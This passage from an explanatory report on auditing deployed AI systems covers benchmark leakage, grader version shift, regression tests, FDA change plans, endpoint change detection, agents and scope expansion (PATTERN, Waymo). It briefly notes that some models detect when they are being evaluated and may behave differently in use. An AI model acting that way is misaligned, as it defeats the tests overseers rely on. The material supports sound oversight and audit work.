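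The questions can also leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect memory. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested language models as reviewers of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Given only the titles of papers from the previous round, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author in 27 cases and was right every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting all 11 of the already decided papers that it said it recognised, when about 5 would have been expected. A test that had not leaked at launch can leak before the next model version, so auditors need to check rising scores across versions against questions written after the newest model was trained.

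Even a new test may have low *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, distinguish what a model has learned, what its data contain, and what the real-world system requires. Scoring outputs against labels compares the model with the data, but does not show whether the labels represent what the system requires. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, add that benchmarks do not currently cover the larger workflows in which models operate. They also note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, and so may behave differently in use. Drawing test cases from real logs reduces both problems.

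Reading thousands of answers is expensive, so many operators have a second language model grade them. The supplier may later replace that model. Guo compared versions of the same product on the same papers, all still under review. The share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Stating a 30% acceptance rate in the instructions did not eliminate either drop. An operator with a fixed pass mark would have seen an apparent collapse in quality, although the papers were the same.

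The two Opus versions agreed more on how papers ranked than on how many to accept. On one set of 57 papers, their percentile ratings had a correlation of 0.73, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. It is hard to say which version is closer to the truth, partly because human ratings are a weak standard. Across more than 36,000 submissions, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

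An operator also cannot assume that newer graders are stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral gave the same score to 93% of proposals, and 59% of the top 30% selection changed, even though its written comments still addressed each proposal specifically.

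Zhang and Yang recommend a different response for each kind of change in scores. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the operator can adjust the pass mark. If items have changed order, no conversion from old scores to new ones will work, and the operator has to score everything again. If the scores have bunched together, the operator should not use the new grader for that task. They suggest about 200 trial gradings on a reference set to find out which kind of change has occurred. They set the limits for this check after seeing some of their data, though the check gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

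A drop in scores during operation could come from the system or from the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two causes using a fixed set of *anchor* items that people have already scored. The current grader regularly rescores some of them, and a betting test of the kind described in the previous section tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones. The anchors never change, so only a change in the grader can widen the gap. Li's monitor identified a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. It also correctly attributed score changes to a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs. Rerunning an ordinary significance test after each new score, a common practice, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

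Under Li's rule, an operator attributes the alarms to the grader whenever the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or soon after it, since a changed grader makes the system's scores unreliable. If the system really did get worse at the same time, the operator could miss it until people regrade a sample of answers. The anchors, which are human-scored items, also become less representative as users start asking different questions, so the operator needs to add new ones while keeping the old ones for comparison.

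### Checking that the measure still fits the goal

An operator can report a measure correctly for years after it has stopped being a good indicator of whether the programme is achieving its purpose. Naveed and colleagues report that practitioners have this problem with technical metrics, which do not reliably predict business outcomes.

The auditor can start by writing down each step between the measure and the goal, with a recent figure for each. For the hospital, the goal is fewer patients deteriorating without help. If the model flags 80% of deteriorating patients but staff respond to only half of the alerts, about 40% get help because of the model. Sensitivity can stay at 80% even if the staff response rate falls to zero.

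Next, the auditor tests whether the measure would change if the model failed. They delete half of the model's correct flags on stored cases and recalculate the measures on the dashboard. At 2% prevalence, sensitivity would halve but accuracy would barely change, so an alarm based on accuracy would probably not go off. The auditor also compares the current system with a trivial alternative, such as flagging nobody or using the rule the hospital had before the model. If the alternative scores better on the chosen measure but would plainly be worse for patients, the measure is unsuitable.

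The auditor then checks whether months or wards with better scores also had better final outcomes. If the relationship is weak or reversed, the auditor can use it to choose which cases to read. It doesn't prove that the measure is wrong, because a warning that prevents the predicted event can be counted as a false alarm, which lowers measured precision, and wards with sicker patients have worse outcomes anyway. A clinician can review random samples of the cases the dashboard counts as successes and as errors, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the system helped. If prompt treatment saved the patient in a third of the "false alarms", the operator needs a different measure.

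When an operator changes the measure, it should calculate both the old and the new one for several months, and use stored records to calculate the new one as far back as the logs allow. Otherwise the new measure will have no earlier values for comparison, and a decline that began before the switch will be invisible.

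## Updates by the owner and by the supplier

Owners often respond to drift by updating the model, which can cause new failures. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change it too, sometimes without telling customers. An auditor reviewing a decision needs to know which version of the model produced it, who approved that version, and which earlier versions they compared it with.

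### Retraining, regression tests and rollback

*Retraining* means fitting a model again, usually on data that include recent cases. It repairs concept drift only if those data contain correct outcomes for the new conditions. Selective labels or successful treatment can make the recorded outcomes misleading, as described in the previous section.

*Regression testing* means running a new version on cases that the old one handled correctly. For example, the owner of the screening tool could retrain it and run both versions on a fixed set of 1,000 documents that contain personal information. Average accuracy is a poor substitute because training reduces total error, and it can do so by improving results on common cases while worsening them on rare ones.

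| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches it | 895 | 25 |
| Old version misses it | 40 | 40 |

The detection rate rises from 92% to 93.5%, but the new version misses 25 documents that the old one caught. If 20 of these come from one partner that writes addresses in an unusual format, that partner's customers are now less well protected.

The improvement in the average is itself uncertain. When both versions process the same n documents, with b newly broken and c newly fixed, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change is:

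(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The estimated improvement here is 1.5 ± 1.6 percentage points. The owner can't be sure that the tool has improved on average, but somebody can read the 25 broken cases today. The owner can also rule out a large decline. If the approval rule tolerates a loss of up to 1 point, the new version passes, because the whole interval lies above −1. Reporting only "no significant difference" would not show this, since a small enough test will almost never find a significant difference.

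The owner can keep a list of cases that every new version must pass, however good its average performance. These include past incidents and cases that test for the most harmful errors, and the owner must keep them out of the training data. An auditor should check the history of this list, because deleting a failed case is an easy way to pass.

*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier version. To make this possible, the owner has to store the old model, its cut-off, the code that prepares its inputs and the software it ran on. Rollback doesn't undo decisions already made. If a faulty version of the screening tool runs for six days, it processes about 2,000 documents. Staff need the version number in the log to find those documents and screen them again.

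The auditor picks an old version and asks staff to restore it in a test environment, where its scores on the frozen data should match the recorded ones. The auditor also matches each version number in the logs to an approval record, and reports any version that handled real cases without approval as a finding, even if it worked well.

### Gradual decline through approved updates

A system can pass every comparison with its previous version and still get steadily worse. Suppose a hospital accepts any update whose sensitivity is at most 1 percentage point below the current version's. If ten updates in a row each lowered sensitivity by 0.9 points, all of them would pass, and sensitivity would fall from 80% to 71%.

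Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the risk is greater with software, because a company can release updates much faster than it can develop drugs.

They simulated several approval policies. An update passed if tests indicated that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by more than 5 points and that at least one had risen. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the final sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs.

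| Versions used for comparison | Steadily worse proposals | Proposals that rise, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the original stays in use | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the latest version allowed bio-creep. Comparing only with the original did badly in the second, because the system had improved so much that it could decline a lot and still be better than the original. An owner should therefore compare each update with both the original and the best version since. The strictest policy in the table compares an update with every approved version and limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15-round window.

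This strictness slows good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the strict policy, compared with 77.1% when updates were compared only with the latest version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) emphasises that the error limit also assumes a stable patient population. In a simulation where changing conditions made bad updates look good for a while, the strict policy averaged 68.7%, lower than the 71.2% average from leaving the original model unchanged.

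Real populations change, so the hospital should keep the original version and the best later one, and run both alongside the latest version on recent cases with known outcomes. If all the versions have declined, the cause is probably outside the model. If only the latest has declined, the update is more likely the cause.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting companies specify future changes, and the method for testing them, in their original application. If the FDA approved both, the company could release those changes without a new review. Feng and colleagues wrote their paper partly because the proposal included no specific designs for the testing method.

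Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 under the name *predetermined change control plan*, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the steps for releasing an update and informing users.
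- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

All changes have to stay within the device's intended use. ContaCT, for example, alerts specialists to suspected blocked arteries in brain scans. It had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% when the FDA reviewed it. A plan for such a tool might let the company retrain it on scans from newer machines if neither figure, measured on fresh test data, falls more than 2 percentage points below that of the originally authorised version. Using the tool to find tumours would need a new application.

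The 2022 law also blocks one route for bio-creep between products. Companies can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. They must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, even if the maker has since changed that device under a plan.

Plans are optional, so an auditor first has to find out whether the FDA authorised one for the device. The auditor then compares every release with the plan, looking for changes the plan doesn't list and tests whose pass mark changed after the results came in. The FDA doesn't review each of these updates beforehand, so the auditor may be the first outsider to review them.

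### Version pinning and the dispute over GPT-4

Many organisations build systems on a language model that a supplier hosts. They can often *pin* the version, meaning their software requests a particular dated release instead of the newest one. An early dispute about OpenAI's GPT-4 shows what can happen when the version changes.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

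| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same, after removing text around the code | 52% | 70% |
| Giving an answer to opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering questions that require several sources | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Their first draft, which tested only prime numbers, led to headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the draft showed a change in behaviour, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of ability. They tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Because the draft had tested only primes,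 this change in guessing looked like a collapse in mathematical skill.

The figures in the table come from a revised version of the test, which used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still showed the fall. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of non-primes. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with small factors, while the revised test included even numbers and multiples of five, some of which the March version classified correctly.

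The revised study also supports their main point. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, which the June version did not follow, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point fall came from the June version no longer following the instruction. Similarly, the June version added formatting marks to its code that stopped it from running. But a customer whose software ran the code directly would have seen the success rate fall from 52% to 10%, whatever the model was capable of.

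Overall scores can also stay almost the same when many individual answers change. On a US medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one point between the two versions, but 28% of its answers changed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

A customer who had pinned the March version would have avoided these changes for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, so pinning mainly gives customers time to run regression tests on the replacement. The owner's monitoring plan should list the withdrawal date as the deadline for those tests.

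### Detecting a changed model from outside

Pinning relies on the supplier to keep serving the same model. The supplier might change the servers or the hidden instructions, or might *quantise* the model (store its numbers less precisely) to save money. Customers can check for such changes by sending requests to the model's *endpoint*, the address where the supplier serves it.

The simplest check is to send a fixed set of prompts at intervals and compare the answers. The customer first has to measure how often the answers differ when the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues put the same opinion questions to each of two versions of GPT-3.5 twice and found that 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% differed between the two versions. If 5% of answers have changed, the customer therefore has little evidence of an update, but a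 change in 27% would be hard to explain by chance.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses maximum mean discrepancy, described in the section on drift, to compare an endpoint's answers with reference answers from the original model or an earlier date. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is measured by counting the positions where both have the same *token* (a word or part of a word).

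With about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes the researchers tried, including quantisation and hidden watermarks, at a 5% false-alarm rate. When they compared text character by character, as customers often must, the test detected every swap between unrelated models but only about 75% of swaps between some closely related ones.

They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's openly published Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had released, and each audit cost less than $1. The size of the difference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on coding problems, so an endpoint that differs doesn't necessarily give worse answers. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. They published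 their code so others can repeat the test.

A pass is weak evidence that a supplier is honest, because it covers only the prompts tested and the supplier could serve a different model for other requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models, along with a method that identifies models from their answers to special prompts. Both methods cast doubt on what one reseller sold as GPT-5.

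Tracking token probabilities is far cheaper. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every possible one, and some suppliers report the logarithms of the highest. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record these values. After ten requests in each period, they average the values for each of the k tokens and calculate

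S = (1/k) × Σ |average before − average after|

If three tokens averaged −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 before and −0.26, −1.90 and −3.40 after, S is (0.06 + 0.20 + 0.10)/3 = 0.12. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in varying batches. The analyst therefore uses random reshuffling to judge whether S is larger than chance would explain.

They compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The detection score in the table is the AUROC for telling altered models from unaltered ones, so random guessing would score 0.5.

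| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Many of the alterations were tiny, which helps explain why Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its original evaluation.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for up to several months each and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved openly published models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. The researchers therefore could not establish how many of the 37 were real. The method also requires token probabilities, which only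 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, reported.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They search for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model gives either token about half the time, and a slight change to the model breaks the tie. If the model has not changed, three answers to one such prompt will still all match 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, so a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening on all five of five independent prompts is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000.

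With five prompts and three answers to each, their method had a detection score of 0.90 and would cost about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best comparable method scored 0.88 and cost $67. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public change log of the supplier Together AI confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a Mistral model went to an entirely different model.

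These sensitive methods detect that something has changed, but can't distinguish a harmful update from a harmless change of server. Because they examine only the first token, they can also miss a change that makes answers shorter. A sensible arrangement is to run a cheap probe every hour, and the owner's regression tests on a regular schedule and after each alarm. The auditor can then check whether each alarm and each entry in the supplier's change log led to a test.

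### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Faults that affect only some requests, such as routing errors that send them to misconfigured servers, are harder for customers to detect. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models. Chauvin and colleagues, citing Anthropic's account, report that the problem went undetected for weeks, although at its peak it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

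Suppose a customer had sent 15 probes during the peak. If each request was equally likely to be affected, the chance that at least one hit a faulty server was 1 − 0.84¹⁵, or about 93%. But most of the probes would have worked normally, and one or two odd answers look like ordinary randomness.

The customer's own quality checks would also have been slow to detect the fault. If 5% of normal answers and 20% of degraded ones were unacceptable, the overall rate would have risen only from 5% to 7.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the customer would have needed to grade about 1,600 answers from before the fault and 1,600 from during it. At 100 answers a week, grading the second group alone would have taken 16 weeks.

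Customers would probably have noticed individual bad answers and complaints long before they had statistical proof. Resending a failed prompt might have produced a good answer, which would have made the problem look random. Logging the time and request number of every failure would have helped the supplier trace which servers had handled the failed requests. An auditor can check that the operator keeps such a log and that the contract requires the supplier to report faults.

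### Agents

An *agent* is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as databases or payment systems. Its behaviour can change even when the model stays the same. Suppose an agent handles refunds, and the payment company changes its tool to take amounts in cents instead of dollars. The agent enters "50" for a $50 refund, and the customer receives 50 cents. Testing the model alone would not detect this error.

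An AI system's instructions matter as much as its tools. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered system prompts, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. xAI and one of its co-founders blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

Memory is harder to control because an agent that stores notes from past tasks changes a little with each use, without a release to approve. The owner can save a copy of the memory at launch and at regular intervals, and treat any large change as an update.

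The baseline for an agent must therefore include the model version, system prompt, tool descriptions, memory and any documents it searches. With these on record, an auditor can look for the cause of a decline by restoring one part at a time. Suppose the refund agent completed 92% of 200 stored tasks at launch and completes 79% now. Restoring the old prompt gives 80%, clearing the memory gives 79%, and restoring the old tool gives 91%, so the tool is the likely cause. The auditor should run these tests on a copy of the payment system so that the agent doesn't issue real refunds.

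Small losses in reliability compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 98% per step, this drops to about 67%.

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, add in *AI Assurance* that an agent can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. The refund agent might pay the right amount without checking that the customer had returned the goods. It would pass a test that checks only the amount, and the fault would appear when a dishonest customer asked for a refund. The researchers recommend testing the steps as well as the result, and advise owners to keep every version of a prompt and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

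### When to switch a system off

Sometimes no update is good enough. Owners find it easier to retire a system if they set the conditions before launch, when they have less money and reputation invested in it. Reasonable conditions include:

- Performance has left the acceptable range, and neither retraining nor rollback restores it.
- A simpler or cheaper method does nearly as well.
- The owner can no longer measure performance, for example because the true outcomes have stopped arriving.
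- The supplier is withdrawing the model, and its replacement fails the regression tests.

The second condition requires a comparison with the best alternative. The screening tool catches 460 of the 500 documents a month that contain personal information, and each miss costs $300. Suppose a simple rule that searches for patterns such as telephone numbers catches 440 and sends staff as many documents as the tool does. The tool then prevents an extra 20 × $300 = $6,000 of harm a month. If it costs $8,000 a month more to run than the rule, the owner should retire it, even though it is more accurate and its performance has not declined.

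The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave a similar reason for ending SoKAT, a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis staff could respond. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026, GAO-26-107859), officials concluded that SoKAT didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost, and VA retired it in January 2023, before it entered production.

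Stopping before full use probably cost VA less than stopping later would have, but VA officials told GAO they had not documented any lessons. VA was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention, and the teams working on them could have used a record of what SoKAT detected, what it missed and how it compared with existing methods. An auditor of one of those later tools would want the same record to check whether VA had tested for weaknesses it already knew about.

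SoKAT was one of 13 AI purchases that GAO examined in depth, a sample not meant to represent all federal AI. Two others, both at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, had also ended by February 2026. One of these assessed disaster damage from aerial images. Officials had found that it had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, but they had not documented the feedback they gave the vendor. GAO recommended that VA and three other agencies require staff to record lessons from AI purchases, and all four agreed.

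Retiring a system needs its own checks. Other software may still send requests to the old system or rely on scores it produced months ago, so the auditor should look for traffic after the official end date. Staff need a working replacement, and if the work returns to them, there must be enough people to do it. The owner should keep the baseline, the logs and a version of the model that still runs until the period for complaints and legal claims has passed, because someone may challenge a decision after the system is retired.

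## When a system's use expands

When an operator uses a system for more than its approval covers, earlier tests can become irrelevant even if the model hasn't changed. This *scope expansion* usually happens in small steps. A tool works well for one team, another team asks for access, and a manager begins to rely on its scores for a decision its developers never considered. Scope expansion doesn't change the version number, so an auditor who only reviews updates will miss it.

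### Four ways that use widens

Extending a system to more people or places changes the mix of inputs, which is data drift caused by the operator. If the hospital from the section on performance measures extends its deterioration model to a maternity unit where only 2% of patients deteriorate, precision falls from 47% to 14%, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Higher volume can also cause problems, even when the model's scores don't change. On the original wards, the model flags 170 of every 1,000 patients, so a team that can visit 400 patients a month can answer the alerts from about 2,350. If the hospital extends the model to 6,000 similar patients a month, it gets 1,020 alerts and 620 of them go unanswered.

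A new task changes which outcome needs to be tested. The hospital tested whether patients with low scores stay stable in a ward where nurses check on them. A bed manager who uses low scores to decide whom to send home needs to know who will stay well without nurses. Some patients may be stable only because of their care in the ward, and the launch tests don't identify them.

Sometimes the score and the outcome stay the same, but they are used for a more serious decision. When an alert leads to an extra check, a false alert wastes ten minutes of a nurse's time. If the hospital starts using the same alert to allocate its last intensive care bed, a false alert could lead to another patient's death. The acceptable range for errors was based on the harm those errors could do, so the operator has to work it out again.

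Finally, the operator may cut back human review. The screening tool in the earlier sections flags about 1,000 documents a month, of which 460 contain personal information. While staff check every flag, the other 540 only take up reading time. If managers let the tool delete flagged text without review, it will damage 540 harmless documents a month. The launch tests only covered the tool with staff checking its flags.

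The new evidence an audit needs depends on how the system's use has expanded. Use on a new population requires a fresh sample, and use for a new task requires new ground truth. If the system is used for a higher-stakes decision, the audit may need only a new acceptable range and cut-off. If people review the output less, the audit needs to test the whole process as it will now run.

### PATTERN and home confinement

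The US prison system offers a well-documented case of a tool being given a new task and a more consequential decision at the same time. The First Step Act of 2018 led the Department of Justice to create PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). The tool adds and subtracts points for factors such as age, sex, initial crime and history of violence, then sorts prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk of reoffending (MLFA, *Guidance of Inmate Release During COVID 19*, 2020).

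By 15 January 2020 every federal prisoner had received a first assessment, according to the Department of Justice. Attorney General William Barr said prisoners would now have a greater incentive to join programmes that prepare them for life after prison. Under the Act, prisoners can earn credits for taking part, and those at minimum or low risk can use the credits to move earlier to home confinement or supervised release.

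Ten weeks later, on 26 March, Barr gave the scores another use. COVID-19 was spreading in prisons, and he told the Bureau of Prisons to move some vulnerable prisoners to home confinement. Officials were to weigh several factors, including the prisoner's conduct, security level and crime. But a PATTERN score of "anything above a minimum" ruled out priority treatment, the legal news site Law & Crime reported. MLFA gives the limit at the time as 10 points for men and 9 for women.

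PATTERN was now being used, unchanged, to answer a different question. A prisoner in home confinement is still serving a sentence under restrictions, so their chance of committing a crime there may differ from the chance after ordinary release. The consequences of a mistake had also changed. In January, a score a few points too high could delay a prisoner's use of credits, but in April it could keep a sick 70-year-old in a prison with an outbreak.

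A simple calculation shows why the cut-off needed fresh thought. Let H be the harm done when a released prisoner reoffends, and D the harm of keeping someone inside who would not have reoffended. If p is the probability of reoffending, release does less expected harm when

p × H < (1 − p) × D, which means p < D/(D + H)

If H is four times D, officials should release people whose risk is below 20%. If an outbreak makes imprisonment four times as harmful, D equals H and the limit rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but on this reasoning a more dangerous prison always justifies a higher limit. But Barr's limit was stricter than the one for using credits, because it excluded the low-risk category.

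In Barr's defence, the memo set an order of priority and did not exclude other inmates. If officials can process only a few transfers a week, it makes some sense to start with the people least likely to reoffend. Barr later widened the review to "all at-risk inmates" under emergency powers from Congress, according to the memo reproduced by Criminal Legal News (2020).

A tighter limit can also change how a tool treats different groups. The Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr's COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* (2020) warned that the plan could create racial disparities. A simple example shows why this is plausible. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, one group's average is half a standard deviation higher, and people who score below a cut-off are admitted. A cut-off at the lower group's average admits 50% of that group and 31% of the other,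 a ratio of 1.6. Moving the cut-off down one standard deviation admits 16% and 7%, a ratio of 2.4. A fairness test at the old cut-off would therefore have understated the relative gap at the new one. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (April 2020), a coalition of civil rights groups asked Barr to withdraw the memo and raised particular concerns about PATTERN.

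The scoring then changed during the pandemic. ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* describes Blayne Davis, a prisoner convicted of fraud, whose scores in late April made him minimum risk under the old system and who had expected to qualify for home detention. An unpublished Bureau document left in prison some people who had qualified for release, with little explanation, according to Prison Legal News' *Secret BOP Document Raises Risk Factors, Security Levels of Prisoners*. An auditor would need the scoring rules in force on the date of each decision and the reason for the cut-off. The department's inspector general agreed to examine how the Bureau had carried out Barr's directive.

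### Waymo's move to freeways

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had carried passengers on city streets for years before it added freeways in five US metropolitan areas. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered its driverless cars off the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

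Two incidents came just before the order. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said neither incident caused a collision or an injury, but it suspended driverless freeway rides in every market. It continued to operate on city streets.

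The DMV acted on a pattern that had begun in the spring. Waymo gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
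| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway rides begin to resume |
| 29 June | Every car capable of driverless operation has the new software |

The filing describes a fault specific to the new road type, in which the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo recalled only the vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Its monitoring worked in that a safety committee met within a day or two of the largest clusters of incidents, then restricted driving. The repair was less successful, since cars entered another closure about four months after the service resumed.

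Throughout this period Waymo could point to an excellent safety record. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But this is weak evidence about freeway safety, partly because the analysis covers only surface streets. Waymo explains on its safety pages that its freeway mileage is still too limited to include.

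Including freeways in the total would not have helped much. Waymo's figures to March 2026 give 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.91 for human drivers. If 2% of the next 100 million miles were on freeways, where humans had one injury crash per million miles and Waymo's cars had five, the cars would have about 80 injury crashes in all, compared with 385 for humans. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%, even though Waymo's cars would have five times as many injury crashes as humans on freeways.

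Freeway data alone would take a long time to settle the question. If crashes occur independently at a rate r per million miles, the probability of seeing none in n million miles is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

upper 95% limit on r ≈ 3/n

The benchmark for human drivers on the streets Waymo uses is 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If the freeway benchmark were the same, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 13 million freeway miles without such a crash to show that they do better than human drivers.

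An auditor should also measure the share of encountered closures that the cars entered, rather than count injuries. A car can drive through a construction zone many times before it hits anybody, and the 16 entries described above would add nothing to an injury total if none ended in a crash. By the same formula, showing that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 closures without an entry. The auditor should base this sample on the number of closures rather than the number of cars. All 13 cars in the spring made their mistakes on three dates, probably because cars running the same software tend to fail in the same way at the same place.

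Pooled records can hide poor results in one city as easily as on one type of road. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but more than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's figures to March 2026 show 79% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both findings could be right, because they cover different kinds of crash and different years.

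### How an auditor finds expansion

Operators seldom record that a system's use has expanded, because the people who expand it often don't know what the original approval covered. The auditor compares the statement of intended use with several kinds of evidence.

- *Logs* show who uses the system, how often and on what inputs. The auditor can count monthly requests by department and look for names that the approval doesn't mention. One account that sends 3,000 requests a day is probably another piece of software, so the auditor has to find out what that software does with the answers.
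- *Contracts and invoices* show extra licences, new modules and jumps in volume, sometimes before anyone has updated the technical documents.
- *User permissions* show who could use the system. If the hospital approved the model for 40 nurses and 210 people have access, including the billing office, the auditor asks why.
- *Interviews* show how much weight the output carries. Asking staff to walk through the last case they handled works better than asking whether they follow the policy. It also helps to ask what they would do if the system were down for a week. If they say that decisions would stop, a tool that the operator approved as advice has become something more.

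Logs rarely record why somebody wanted an output, so the auditor also draws a random sample and traces each item to the decision it influenced. If 12 of 300 outputs served a purpose outside the approval, the estimate is 4%, give or take 2 percentage points. For a use that makes up a share s of all outputs, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

In a random sample of 300 outputs, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding a use that accounts for 1% of the total. In a system with 10,000 outputs a month, a use of that size could involve 100 people's cases, and the sample could easily miss a rarer one. It makes sense to take extra samples from new departments, unusual hours and accounts with sudden growth. For a general-purpose chatbot, the auditor can remove personal details from a sample of requests and sort them by task.

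The auditor checks for reduced review by calculating the share of outputs that took effect before anyone opened them. If that share has risen from 0% at launch to 35%, over a third of cases now go through a process that nobody tested, even if the written procedure still requires review.

### What official inventories show

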